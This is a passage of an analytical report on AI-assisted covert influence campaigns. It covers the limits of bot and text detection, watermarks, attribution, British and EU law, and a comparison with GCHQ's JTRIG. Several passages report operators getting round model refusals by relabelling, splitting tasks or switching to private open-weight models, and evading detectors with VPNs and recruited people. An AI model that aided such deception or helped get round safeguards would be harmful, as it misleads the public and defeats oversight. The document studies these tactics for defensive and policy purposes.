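Detectors also perform poorly on operators absent from their training data, even when those operators aren't trying to evade detection. Tian and Rizoiu trained several common types of detector on one country's accounts and tested them on another's. The detectors' scores fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.52–0.55, where guessing would score about 0.5.

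Some published results look far better. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported 98.46% accuracy on a collection of real Twitter accounts that posted AI-written text and 97.50% on simulated accounts. Their detector combines profile details, patterns of posting and reposting, and the results of two text detectors.

The first figure probably overstates how well the detector would work on a live platform. The human accounts came from separate and mostly older collections, so the detector may have learned differences between the collections as well as between people and machines. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that randomly chosen ordinary accounts make such tests too easy. It recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often, and testing the detector on data newer than its training data.

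### Detecting machine-written text

Many text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is more predictable on average than human writing. These detectors are less reliable on short posts, which have so few words that one unusual name can change the average a lot.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured how text length affects three detectors, and the table gives results for two. It set a separate threshold for each length so that the detectors would wrongly flag about 5% of human texts. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 50 tokens are fewer than about 40 English words.

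| Length in tokens | Machine text caught by Binoculars | Machine text caught by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4% |
| 50 | 22% | 10% |
| 100 | 29% | 21% |
| 200 | 59% | 36% |

When texts were ten tokens long, the log-likelihood detector flagged machine text slightly less often than human text. Janga and Zhan estimated that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text, far more than most comments contain. Their texts came from an encyclopedia, news stories and product reviews, and two fairly small models generated the machine versions, so the figures could differ for social media posts.

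A threshold chosen on long texts can also be badly wrong for short ones. If the average score of human writing does not change with length, the share of human texts wrongly flagged at length n is:

*1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))*

Here n₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 2.33 for a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts. At a quarter of the original length, z × √(n/n₀) falls to 1.16 and the share of human texts wrongly flagged rises to 12%. The average Binoculars score for human texts stayed steady across lengths, but a threshold meant to flag 5% of them at 200 tokens flagged 29% at ten tokens.

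Studies of Reddit have run into the same limit. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that its detector did not reliably catch machine-written comments and that many posts were too short to score. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) scored only texts of at least 250 tokens, which makes its detections more trustworthy but leaves out the short replies that make up much of an online argument.

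### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because covert comments are rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 comments are covert, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 covert comments but also flag 19,800 of the other 990,000, so only about a third of its 29,300 alarms would be correct.

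The next table shows the same calculation with published error rates, on the assumption that a machine wrote all the covert comments and none of the honest ones.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Binoculars at 50 tokens, in Janga and Zhan's test | 2,200 | 49,500 | 4% |
| A stricter detector that catches half and wrongly flags 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

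The figures for the stricter detector come from *NormDetect* (2026). Being strict helps if missing half of the campaign is acceptable. However, *NormDetect* also found that several detectors flagged too many people in particular sections of a site, even when their overall false-alarm rate was low. A forum with many formal writers could get far more than its share of the 990 false alarms.

Detectors that classify whole accounts have the same problem when covert accounts are rare. If one account in 100 were covert, Tian and Rizoiu's improved detector would raise nearly 12 false alarms for each true one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only flags an account for someone to check, but not if it removes the account.

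### Pooling an account's comments

An obvious remedy is to judge an account by all of its comments. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human comments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag both of two given comments by the same person only 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%), and all of three or four almost never.

A detector's errors on one user's comments are correlated because the same person wrote them all. If 4% of users write in a stiff, regular style, and the detector wrongly flags half of their comments but nobody else's, its overall error rate is 2%. The chance that it wrongly flags two comments by a randomly chosen user is 4% × 50% × 50%, or 1%, which is 25 times the 0.04% expected if the errors were independent. More comments from these users would only make the wrong result look more certain.

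Janga and Zhan cite earlier research showing that non-native English writers are more likely to have their work wrongly flagged as machine-generated. Pooling could therefore turn occasional errors about such a writer into a confident false accusation.

Pooling is still useful because it averages out the errors that come from short texts. Wang and colleagues score all of a user's tweets, then record the average score, the spread of scores and the proportion of tweets that look machine-written. They treat these figures as supporting evidence alongside the account's behaviour, which seems the right use for them.

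### AI-written text is not proof of deception

Even a detector that identified AI-written text perfectly could not separate covert comments from honest ones, because people also use language models to translate, correct their grammar or tidy up an argument they sincerely believe. Suppose that a tenth of the honest comments in the earlier example were AI-written in these ways. With the same error rates as before, the detector would flag about 112,000 honest comments, and only 8% of all the comments it flagged would be covert. Most of the flagged honest comments would indeed be AI-written.

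*Machines in the Crowd?* found that r/askscience and r/malefashionadvice were among the Reddit communities with the highest shares of AI-written comments in 2023. Some of those comments may have been spam, but most were probably not part of covert political campaigns.

Text that people and models write together is even harder to detect. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on Chinese texts of this kind. With thresholds meant to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, many detectors did little better than chance. In "cyborg" propaganda, real supporters edit and repost material from a hidden supplier. The text may look human, the account belongs to a real person, and the wording contains no trace of the supplier.

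### Watermarks, location labels and proof of personhood

Three other measures don't rely on guesses from style or behaviour. Each would also reveal information about honest users, and an operator can evade all three by recruiting real people.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. In a common design, a secret rule marks half of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Anyone with the rule can count them. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, and would contain 130 or more by chance less than once in 10,000 times. In a 20-word text, the same proportion is 13 green words, and an unmarked text would contain at least that many about 13% of the time. Watermark detection therefore also needs long texts, although its false-alarm rate is easier to calculate than that of other detectors.

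A watermark that shows only that a model wrote the text does little to reduce users' anonymity. One that encoded the customer's identity would be far more useful for tracing operators, but it could also expose a whistleblower who had used a model to edit a complaint. An operator can avoid either kind by running an open-weight model without the watermark or by having another model rewrite the text. If a recruited influencer puts the campaign's message in her own words, the text will have no watermark.

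Location labels show the country or region an account connects from. X's label gave editors a reason to doubt "Ervin B. Hoskins", an invented American journalist whose account connected from West Asia. But a label can be dangerous for a dissident who pretends to live abroad but posts from home. Operators can disguise their connection with a VPN, and the dissident can too if she knows about the label in time. Recruited locals need no disguise. The researchers whom Dark Clark's operators hired in Latin America, for example, would have had accurate labels.

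A personhood check requires proof that an account belongs to a human being. Reddit checks only whether a person is behind a suspected account. A stricter system would limit each person to one account, which would have seriously hindered the Zurich researchers, who used 34 accounts, and the service that ran more than 100 personas.

The stricter system also threatens anonymity more. If it relies on identity documents, someone holds a record linking names to accounts, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Cryptography can let a user prove to a site that she is a unique person without giving her name, but some organization still has to decide who qualifies, and people without documents may be excluded. An operator could respond by renting accounts from people who had passed the check. A hundred accounts would then require a hundred willing people, which would cost more than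 inventing a hundred identities, and any of those people could report the operation.

These measures can do little more than make influence operations harder to run. Schroeder and colleagues make this the main aim of technical defences because they expect attackers to adapt, for instance by training swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements. They propose that platforms monitor continuously for unlikely coordination, with public audits, and offer users optional labels on posts that probably come from a swarm. Audits matter because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, so a platform may not look hard for them on its own.

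### What researchers can get from platforms

Outsiders can use the network method only if they can collect posts in bulk, and that has become harder on some of the largest platforms. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow public posts, and it now offers approved researchers a more controlled library. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Their research must concern risks within the EU, so a study of a campaign aimed only at Filipinos might not qualify.

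Telegram is more open in that its official interface gives access to messages in public channels, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis used it to collect more than a million. But Telegram does not publish data on accounts it has removed, so they had no known covert channels to test their detectors on and had to invent some.

Researchers can rarely follow a campaign from one platform to another. Olejnik and colleagues point out in *IO Factory* that the available data is fragmented and that important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded. For example, a researcher who sees only the posts on X would miss a Telegram channel where the same operators tried out their story a week earlier.

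The shortage of labelled examples may be the biggest problem in detecting AI-run campaigns. The most recent campaign in Tian and Rizoiu's November 2026 study dates from February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so they had to simulate agents that adapt. Silva and colleagues say most platforms are so opaque that data on past and current operations is extremely hard to obtain. Existing labels cover only operations that a platform caught, so a detector can score well on them and still miss the kinds of campaign that platforms have always missed.

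## Detection by AI companies, attribution and the law

A company that hosts an AI model can read what operators ask the model to do, evidence that social media platforms and outside researchers don't have. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 report that a platform usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating, while a developer may see people building it.

### What operators reveal to a model

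In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a six-part plan that included emailing Japanese politicians complaints that purported to come from foreign residents, and using fake accounts to stir up anger about the cost of living. A platform would have seen separate complaints about immigration, prices and American tariffs, with little to suggest that they had one author.

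AI developers can also spot fake personas that have not yet posted anything. In June 2026 Anthropic banned the account of a user who was building a surveillance platform, apparently for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user had Claude write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics and was assembling more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic did not think anyone had used the accounts yet, so social media companies would have had almost no behaviour to detect.

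Operators sometimes identify themselves too. Three people working in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies had Claude write doctrine manuals, rules for personas and schedules for amplifying posts. They used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly mentioned their employers, jobs and locations in conversation. Some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer. A platform that saw only the VPN connections would have missed this evidence.

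Many operations also produce paperwork. The Russian-speaking operator who supplied a Wagner-founded radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts demanding loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then to help score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who drafted internal performance reviews. Such documents suggest that an operation has staff and managers, which would be hard to learn from its posts alone.

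The status reports that the Chinese user brought to ChatGPT were especially useful to OpenAI's investigators. One report contained a rare Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which the investigators then found on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The hashtag led them to another campaign, because one X account that used it had spent a few days in January 2025 insulting a Chinese dissident and a human rights group.

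OpenAI could not check everything in these reports. For example, the user claimed that Chinese operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, an act that would leave no trace online. The reports' admissions of failure are probably more reliable. According to one update, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

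Most requests are much less revealing, because many honest people also need a paragraph translated or a website built. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls such requests a "gray zone" and says the company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request alone. At an OpenAI forum event, company investigators described using AI agents to help find suspicious patterns. False alarms are as much a problem here as for text detectors.

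### What developers lose sight of

Once an operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it directly, so investigators have to search the public internet for text that matches what the model wrote.

In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The gap in followers probably explains most of the gap in views. OpenAI had the prompt but could not establish how the text had reached these accounts. X was better placed to investigate because it could compare the accounts' login records.

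Developers can also miss the beginning of an operation. In the Central African case, Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that the operator had done most of the planning before sending Claude any prompts.

### Tips from outside and between companies

Developers often need outside help to find influence operations. Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic started with a tip from INPACT, the organisation behind the All Eyes on Wagner project, which also independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes how an investigation of a Russian operation began with technical clues published by Meta.

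OpenAI also tipped off Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to ChatGPT. This led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments. The tweets praised the energy minister and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. Anthropic rated the operation Category One because it failed to reach real people.

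AI companies can sometimes discover that an operator has continued after a ban by sharing details of their cases. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a service that used Claude to run more than 100 personas, and it published enough detail for OpenAI to link the service to the same actor. The actor had either moved to another developer or used both all along.

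Published details can also help others act. Anthropic shared the hosting identifier that linked LKM's roughly 70 fake newsrooms, so a hosting company or researcher could look for any sites Anthropic had missed.

### Private models and divided work

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models.

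According to the user's reports, teams in one Chinese province had experimented on their own machines with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and its account does not establish that either model wrote the posts about Takaichi.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is a clearer example. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that the network was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. Meta could not have cut off access to copies running on someone else's servers, so investigators had to work from the websites and their content.

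Platforms can still catch accounts that use a private model. The Chinese user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts in the first few days. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had drawn no reaction. But OpenAI learned about the local models only because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT. If the user had edited them with Qwen instead, OpenAI would have had no record of them.

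Operators can also divide the work between hosted models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that the Russian operators had returned after their ban and were making videos with other companies' AI tools. They used ChatGPT to write what appeared to be the prompts for these videos. A video company that received only a description of a scene might have had no reason to suspect propaganda. It would help if the companies shared evidence, but one of them would first have to become suspicious.

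### What companies choose to publish

Developers also decide which of their findings to publish, and some of those findings affect their own business. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) disclosed one group of Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and a second group connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate over data centres.

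OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an interest in publicising the first case, though that doesn't make the finding false. The company acknowledged that Americans already had these concerns and found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would be as willing to expose a campaign that served its interests.

A news site called The Wire by Acutus made that concern less hypothetical in April 2026. A reporter named "Michael Chen", whom nobody could trace, had emailed a lawyer at Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen almost certainly did not exist. The site had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any reporters or editors.

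Model Republic ran the articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's code was stronger evidence because it did not depend on a detector's error rate. The code included a button for generating a story draft and a field for background information for the AI to use. People seem to have checked the articles quickly, since the median time between settling the AI reviewer's last objection and publishing was ten seconds.

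The evidence about the site's backers was much weaker. *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that only four posts on X had shared the site's articles, about half of them by Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

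Two posts by Hynes do not prove that he ran the site, but Novus is a plausible operator. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) noted that almost all the articles supported issues and companies that Novus represents. Connecting Novus to OpenAI takes several more steps, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". Model Republic's headline made the stronger claim that the political fund "appears to be funding" the site, which the links through Hynes and Novus do not establish.

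OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from the site, which then stopped publishing new articles. OpenAI's more detailed denials concern Leading the Future in general. A spokesperson told WIRED, in a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, that the company had not given the fund "funding or any other support". In another statement, in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI acknowledged that the fund's founders had consulted its executive Chris Lehane when they set it up, but said he had no current role. Neither statement rules out support from Brockman personally.

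None of this shows that OpenAI knew about the site. But if the operators had used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had some of the best evidence and a reason to keep it private.

### Three questions of attribution

Investigators can answer one part of an attribution and still know very little about the others:

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts belong together? | Shared links, timing, wording and domains | Researchers and platforms |
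| Who ran them? | Login records, prompts and hosting accounts | Platforms, AI developers and hosting companies |
| Who ordered or paid for the work? | Contracts, payments, orders and testimony | Clients, contractors, courts and intelligence agencies |

In the Acutus case, the shared code and story database connect the articles to one system. Some evidence suggests who ran that system, but who paid for it is unknown.

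OpenAI got further in attributing Dark Clark, the Russian operation that used a research centre in Latin America as a front. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the operators' ChatGPT sessions covered wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre, since an employee or outside observer would be unlikely to make those decisions. But this did not show who gave the operators their orders, and OpenAI named no Russian agency.

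False flags can mislead investigators because many public clues are easy to fake. An operator can, for example, post during another country's office hours or praise another government. AI also makes language a weaker clue, because an operator can now write fluently in a language they barely know. Similarly, Anthropic has found that technical skill in hacking no longer reliably indicates that a state is responsible, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team.

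Records inside an AI company are harder to fake, but they can still mislead. One user in the Sneer Review case told ChatGPT that they worked for China's propaganda department. An operator who expected OpenAI to read and publish this could have said it to frame China. Most users probably don't write prompts with an investigator in mind, though every published report gives a careful operator more reason to do so. A detail that few outsiders would know, such as the hashtag in the Takaichi report, is better evidence than a user's claim about their employer.

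A false flag can also deceive the people doing the work. If a client hires a firm while posing as someone else, the firm's staff may sincerely name the wrong sponsor. Investigators would need to trace the money or the client's communications to find the mistake.

Contractors make it hard to identify a sponsor even when nobody plants false clues. The Kenyan operator that Anthropic investigated used the same template to promote retail brands and to praise the government. The ruling coalition or a wealthy supporter might have paid for the political tweets, or the operator might have written them for free in the hope of winning a contract. Anthropic thought a link to the coalition was plausible but could not identify the organisation responsible.

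Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or funded the Bangladeshi operator who wrote fake news in its favour. Whoever benefits from a message is a reasonable suspect, but supporters and opportunists also act without orders.

OpenAI traced the posts against data centres to an unnamed Chinese technology company that held several contracts with regional governments, according to CyberScoop. Those contracts make government involvement more likely, but they don't establish that any government ordered these posts, because the company may have acted for someone else.

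### British and European law

Britain's National Security Act 2023 made foreign interference a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must prove a link to a foreign power and prohibited conduct, such as misrepresentation. They must also prove that the defendant intended to cause a harmful effect, such as interfering with how people take part in British politics, or was reckless about causing one.

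Posing as Marta, the invented ferry pilot, could count as misrepresentation because the Act includes lying about one's identity. Presenting true information misleadingly can also count. The link to a foreign power can run through a company, and it is enough that the defendant ought to have known about the link, so a contractor who never asks who the client is may still commit the offence. The prosecutor still needs evidence connecting the work to a foreign power, unless the defendant intended to benefit one.

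The offence does not cover GCHQ when it acts for Britain, because Britain is not a foreign power under the Act. But it can cover people acting for an ally. If people working for the Pentagon used fake personas to deceive British voters, they could be committing an offence, although prosecutors would need the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the British government.

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes foreign interference a priority offence. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering priority offences, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

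A platform needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence before it treats a post as illegal. If a bot made the post, the platform considers the intentions of the person presumed to control the bot. A platform that finds 300 coordinated accounts but can't connect them to a foreign power could therefore have no duty to remove them as foreign interference. Accounts run by a British agency for Britain would also fall outside this duty, though the platform could still remove them under its own rules.

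The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by basing platforms' duties on risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The European Commission can fine platforms that fail to do so up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Fake accounts run by an EU government count as a risk in the same way as those run by Russia. But the duties apply to platforms, so the Act does not punish the government responsible.

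Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires developers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable through machine-readable marks, with some exceptions. An AI system that talks to people must generally make clear that it is an AI. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

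That last exception could matter for sites like Acutus. If such a site published for EU readers, its operators might argue that a quick click counted as human review. They would have more trouble showing that someone held editorial responsibility if they refused to say who.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European equivalent of JTRIG could therefore run unlabelled AI personas without breaking Article 50, provided the system had no other use. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but a covert operator who runs one privately is unlikely to add a label.

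### The closures in Washington

In 2025 the United States closed or cut several federal bodies that had tracked foreign influence campaigns. In February, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, the State Department shut the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Members of the administration said some of this work had contributed to the censorship of Americans.

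The closures matter most for finding out who ordered a campaign. The FBI can obtain records through legal process, and intelligence agencies can intercept communications. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have only their own users' data. Other officials can still obtain records and intercept communications, but fewer offices exist to do this against influence campaigns or to warn the public.

None of these bodies was responsible for policing America's own operations, so when the Pentagon ran its campaign against Chinese vaccines, Facebook had to complain to the White House. A separate federal law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, but it would not have protected the people in the Philippines whom the vaccine campaign targeted.

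### Who oversees British operations today

Britain announced the National Cyber Force in 2020, bringing together staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, SIS and Dstl. In a 2023 paper, the force described a "doctrine of cognitive effect", which includes covert operations to lower adversaries' morale and make them distrust one another or their information. These aims resemble those in JTRIG's papers, though the 2023 paper describes hardly any individual operations.

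Ministers remain central to approval. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the Foreign Secretary can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise break British law. Since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, senior judges have also had to approve most warrants for interception and hacking before the work begins. This is stronger independent control than JTRIG's internal panels provided, but the warrant requirement does not cover an alias that only posts opinions, because that involves neither interception nor hacking.

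Another set of rules covers people who form relationships under a false identity to obtain information, including online. Senior officials inside an agency can usually approve this work without a judge. An operator who befriends a target to learn his plans would normally need such approval, but one who uses an alias only to spread a message might not, because the rules apply to obtaining information through a relationship. The message would still have to serve one of the agency's legal functions.

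In 2017, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office replaced the two commissioners GCHQ had named when defending JTRIG. It inspects the agencies' use of covert sources and reviews ministers' authorisations for acts abroad. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine past operations but has limited access to current ones, and the prime minister can keep sensitive material out of its published reports.

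Anyone who suspects that an agency has acted unlawfully against them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but someone who believes a covert persona is real, for example that "Marta" is a retired ferry pilot, would have no reason to complain.

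## Where JTRIG's record fits AI-run campaigns and where it does not

JTRIG's operators worked before language models could hold a conversation, but people running campaigns with AI have since used versions of most of JTRIG's methods. The table compares practices described in Dhami's interviews and JTRIG's other leaked papers with the closest recent cases.

| JTRIG practice | AI-era counterpart | What changed | Trace left |
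|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases that support a message or another alias | The service that ran more than 100 personas for clients | A model decided whether each persona should comment | The operators' prompts |
| Befriending a target for SIS | Approaches to people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur units | The operator could chat live without knowing Arabic | Drafts and translations on Claude |
| Spoof messages in a real person's name | The cloned activist | A model copied his style and held whole conversations | Prompts, memory files and the contacts' chat histories |
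| Blogs by a target's supposed victims | UN testimony under a Sudanese organisation's name | Real people were meant to read it aloud | A master file naming the intended recipients |
| Inflating page views and promoting videos | The Malaysian platform | Customers could set a number of views for each target | Dashboards, servers and about 1,000 accounts |
| Actions made to look like an adversary's | The school events in Lima | AI wrote reports on the campaign, and people seem to have done the rest | Reports on ChatGPT and press articles |

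The biggest difference between JTRIG's operations and AI-run campaigns is who holds the records. GCHQ kept its own plans and chat logs, and outsiders saw some of them only because of a leak. An operator who uses a hosted model gives much the same information to a private company while the operation is still running.

### Labour

JTRIG's staff of about 120 could have maintained 240 to 360 convincing aliases, at two or three each. The real number was probably much lower, because many of the staff had no aliases. But 360 is not a strict upper limit, since linguists from elsewhere in GCHQ also maintained aliases for blogging.

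The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 accounts, roughly three to four times as many, but the personas were not equally detailed. An account that mostly inflates views and likes only has to look real at a glance, because nobody will question it about its personal history.

The service with more than 100 personas is a fairer comparison because it kept a record of each persona's attributes and past activity. It had fewer personas than the low end of JTRIG's range. To measure how far AI has raised the limit, we would need the number of personas per operator, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many people ran the service.

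AI helps with several problems that JTRIG's staff described, including foreign languages, missing photographs and handing an alias over to a colleague. It helps less with the accounts themselves, which need IP addresses, cookies and a believable history. It also can't meet a target in person. JTRIG's staff wanted advice on plausible excuses for not meeting a target, and a language model could keep writing new ones, but a target who keeps asking will eventually become suspicious.

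### Knowledge of the target

JTRIG could learn from intercepted communications whom a target trusted and whether he had believed the last message. Most AI operators have had only public or scraped data. That makes it much harder to deceive a particular person, who may test a new friend with a question that only an acquaintance could answer.

The operators in Syria came closer to JTRIG's position. According to Anthropic, they had extracted conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. They used Claude to help turn these into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. They also picked out targets with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. That information is useful as a threat only to someone who can call on Chinese domestic security.

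An impersonator can also collect private information simply by talking to people, as the operators who cloned the activist did.

Some states may soon have both intercepts and AI. Anthropic found a consultant for Mali's national security authorities using Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Claude helped build the software but did not analyse the intercepts, and the case involved surveillance rather than influence. But an agency that fed intercepts to a model could give its personas the advantage JTRIG had from them, without employing a staff like JTRIG's.

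Dhami cited research that found little evidence that psychological profiling predicts behaviour accurately. Someone posing as a target's friend would probably gain more from knowing that the target's brother is ill than from any personality score.

### Restraint

JTRIG's lawyers and approval panels could change or block an operation. Dhami suggested that better evidence of success might make the panels less risk-averse, especially about ethically complex operations. That implies the panels may sometimes have held operations back.

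A model's refusals replace only a small part of this. In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in a system for scoring the radio station's staff, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept using it. Claude also declined several requests from the operators in Syria, including one for large numbers of fake personas, but the recruitment attempt continued.

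A panel that approves an operation knows what its parts are for, but a model may receive only one harmless-looking part at a time. A model also has no reason to refuse much of the work. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked four chatbots to argue for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants or against a higher minimum wage. The chatbots complied in every conversation. This was reasonable because both are ordinary political positions, but a covert operator could make the same request.

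An AI model's refusals have one advantage over JTRIG's panels. The panels included analysts from the teams that helped plan the operations, while an AI developer normally has no stake in whether an operation succeeds. A commercial operator may never have had a panel, so a refusal could be the only objection to its operation. An intelligence agency that adopted AI would presumably keep its lawyers, and would also face refusals unless it ran its own model.

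Automation also reduces the number of people who might object or leak documents, as Snowden did. If two people ran 100 personas with a private model, they would have far fewer colleagues who might do either.

### Audience

According to Dhami, a message influences someone only if they notice it, understand it, accept it, remember it and act on it. AI makes messages easier to produce, but most campaigns fail because their targets never notice the messages.

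Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard that step is. On Meta's platforms, they advertised a conversation with a political chatbot and offered people a dollar to take part. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

They also estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The video's lasting effect in the survey was about 5 percentage points, so keeping 1% of it means persuading one viewer in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 views, that costs $100. The median expert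 expected the video to keep 14% of its effect, which would cut the cost to about $7 and make it much cheaper than the chatbot.

A covert operator who posts where people are already reading does not have to recruit them, but each reader gives the message much less attention. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that mass influence depends on the number of people who see a message as well as its effect on each of them. A comment that persuades 1% of its 200 readers changes two minds, while a newspaper story that persuades 0.1% of 100,000 readers changes 100.

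JTRIG's record fits AI-run campaigns well on the difficulty of influencing the public. The video for Syrians that Al-Bassam linked to the unit had only about 300 views. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mainly help less capable political actors produce content and monitor people, while lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Someone trying to deceive a single official doesn't face this difficulty, because only that official has to read the message.

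### Effect

The largest experiments on AI persuasion show that it can change political opinions when people pay attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

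Most covert comments are closer to a leaflet than to a conversation, and the study also tested a fixed 200-word message. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, differences of 2.9 and 3.6 points. This implies that the fixed message still moved opinions by about seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained for the one model with follow-up data.

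Personalising the argument added only 0.43 points on average. This is consistent with the Zurich experiment, where profiling users made almost no difference, and suggests that JTRIG's intercepts would have helped little in persuading the public. However, the study used personal details such as age and party, so we can infer little from it about how useful a target's private messages are to someone impersonating his friend.

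The study also found that an operator would not need the best commercial model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

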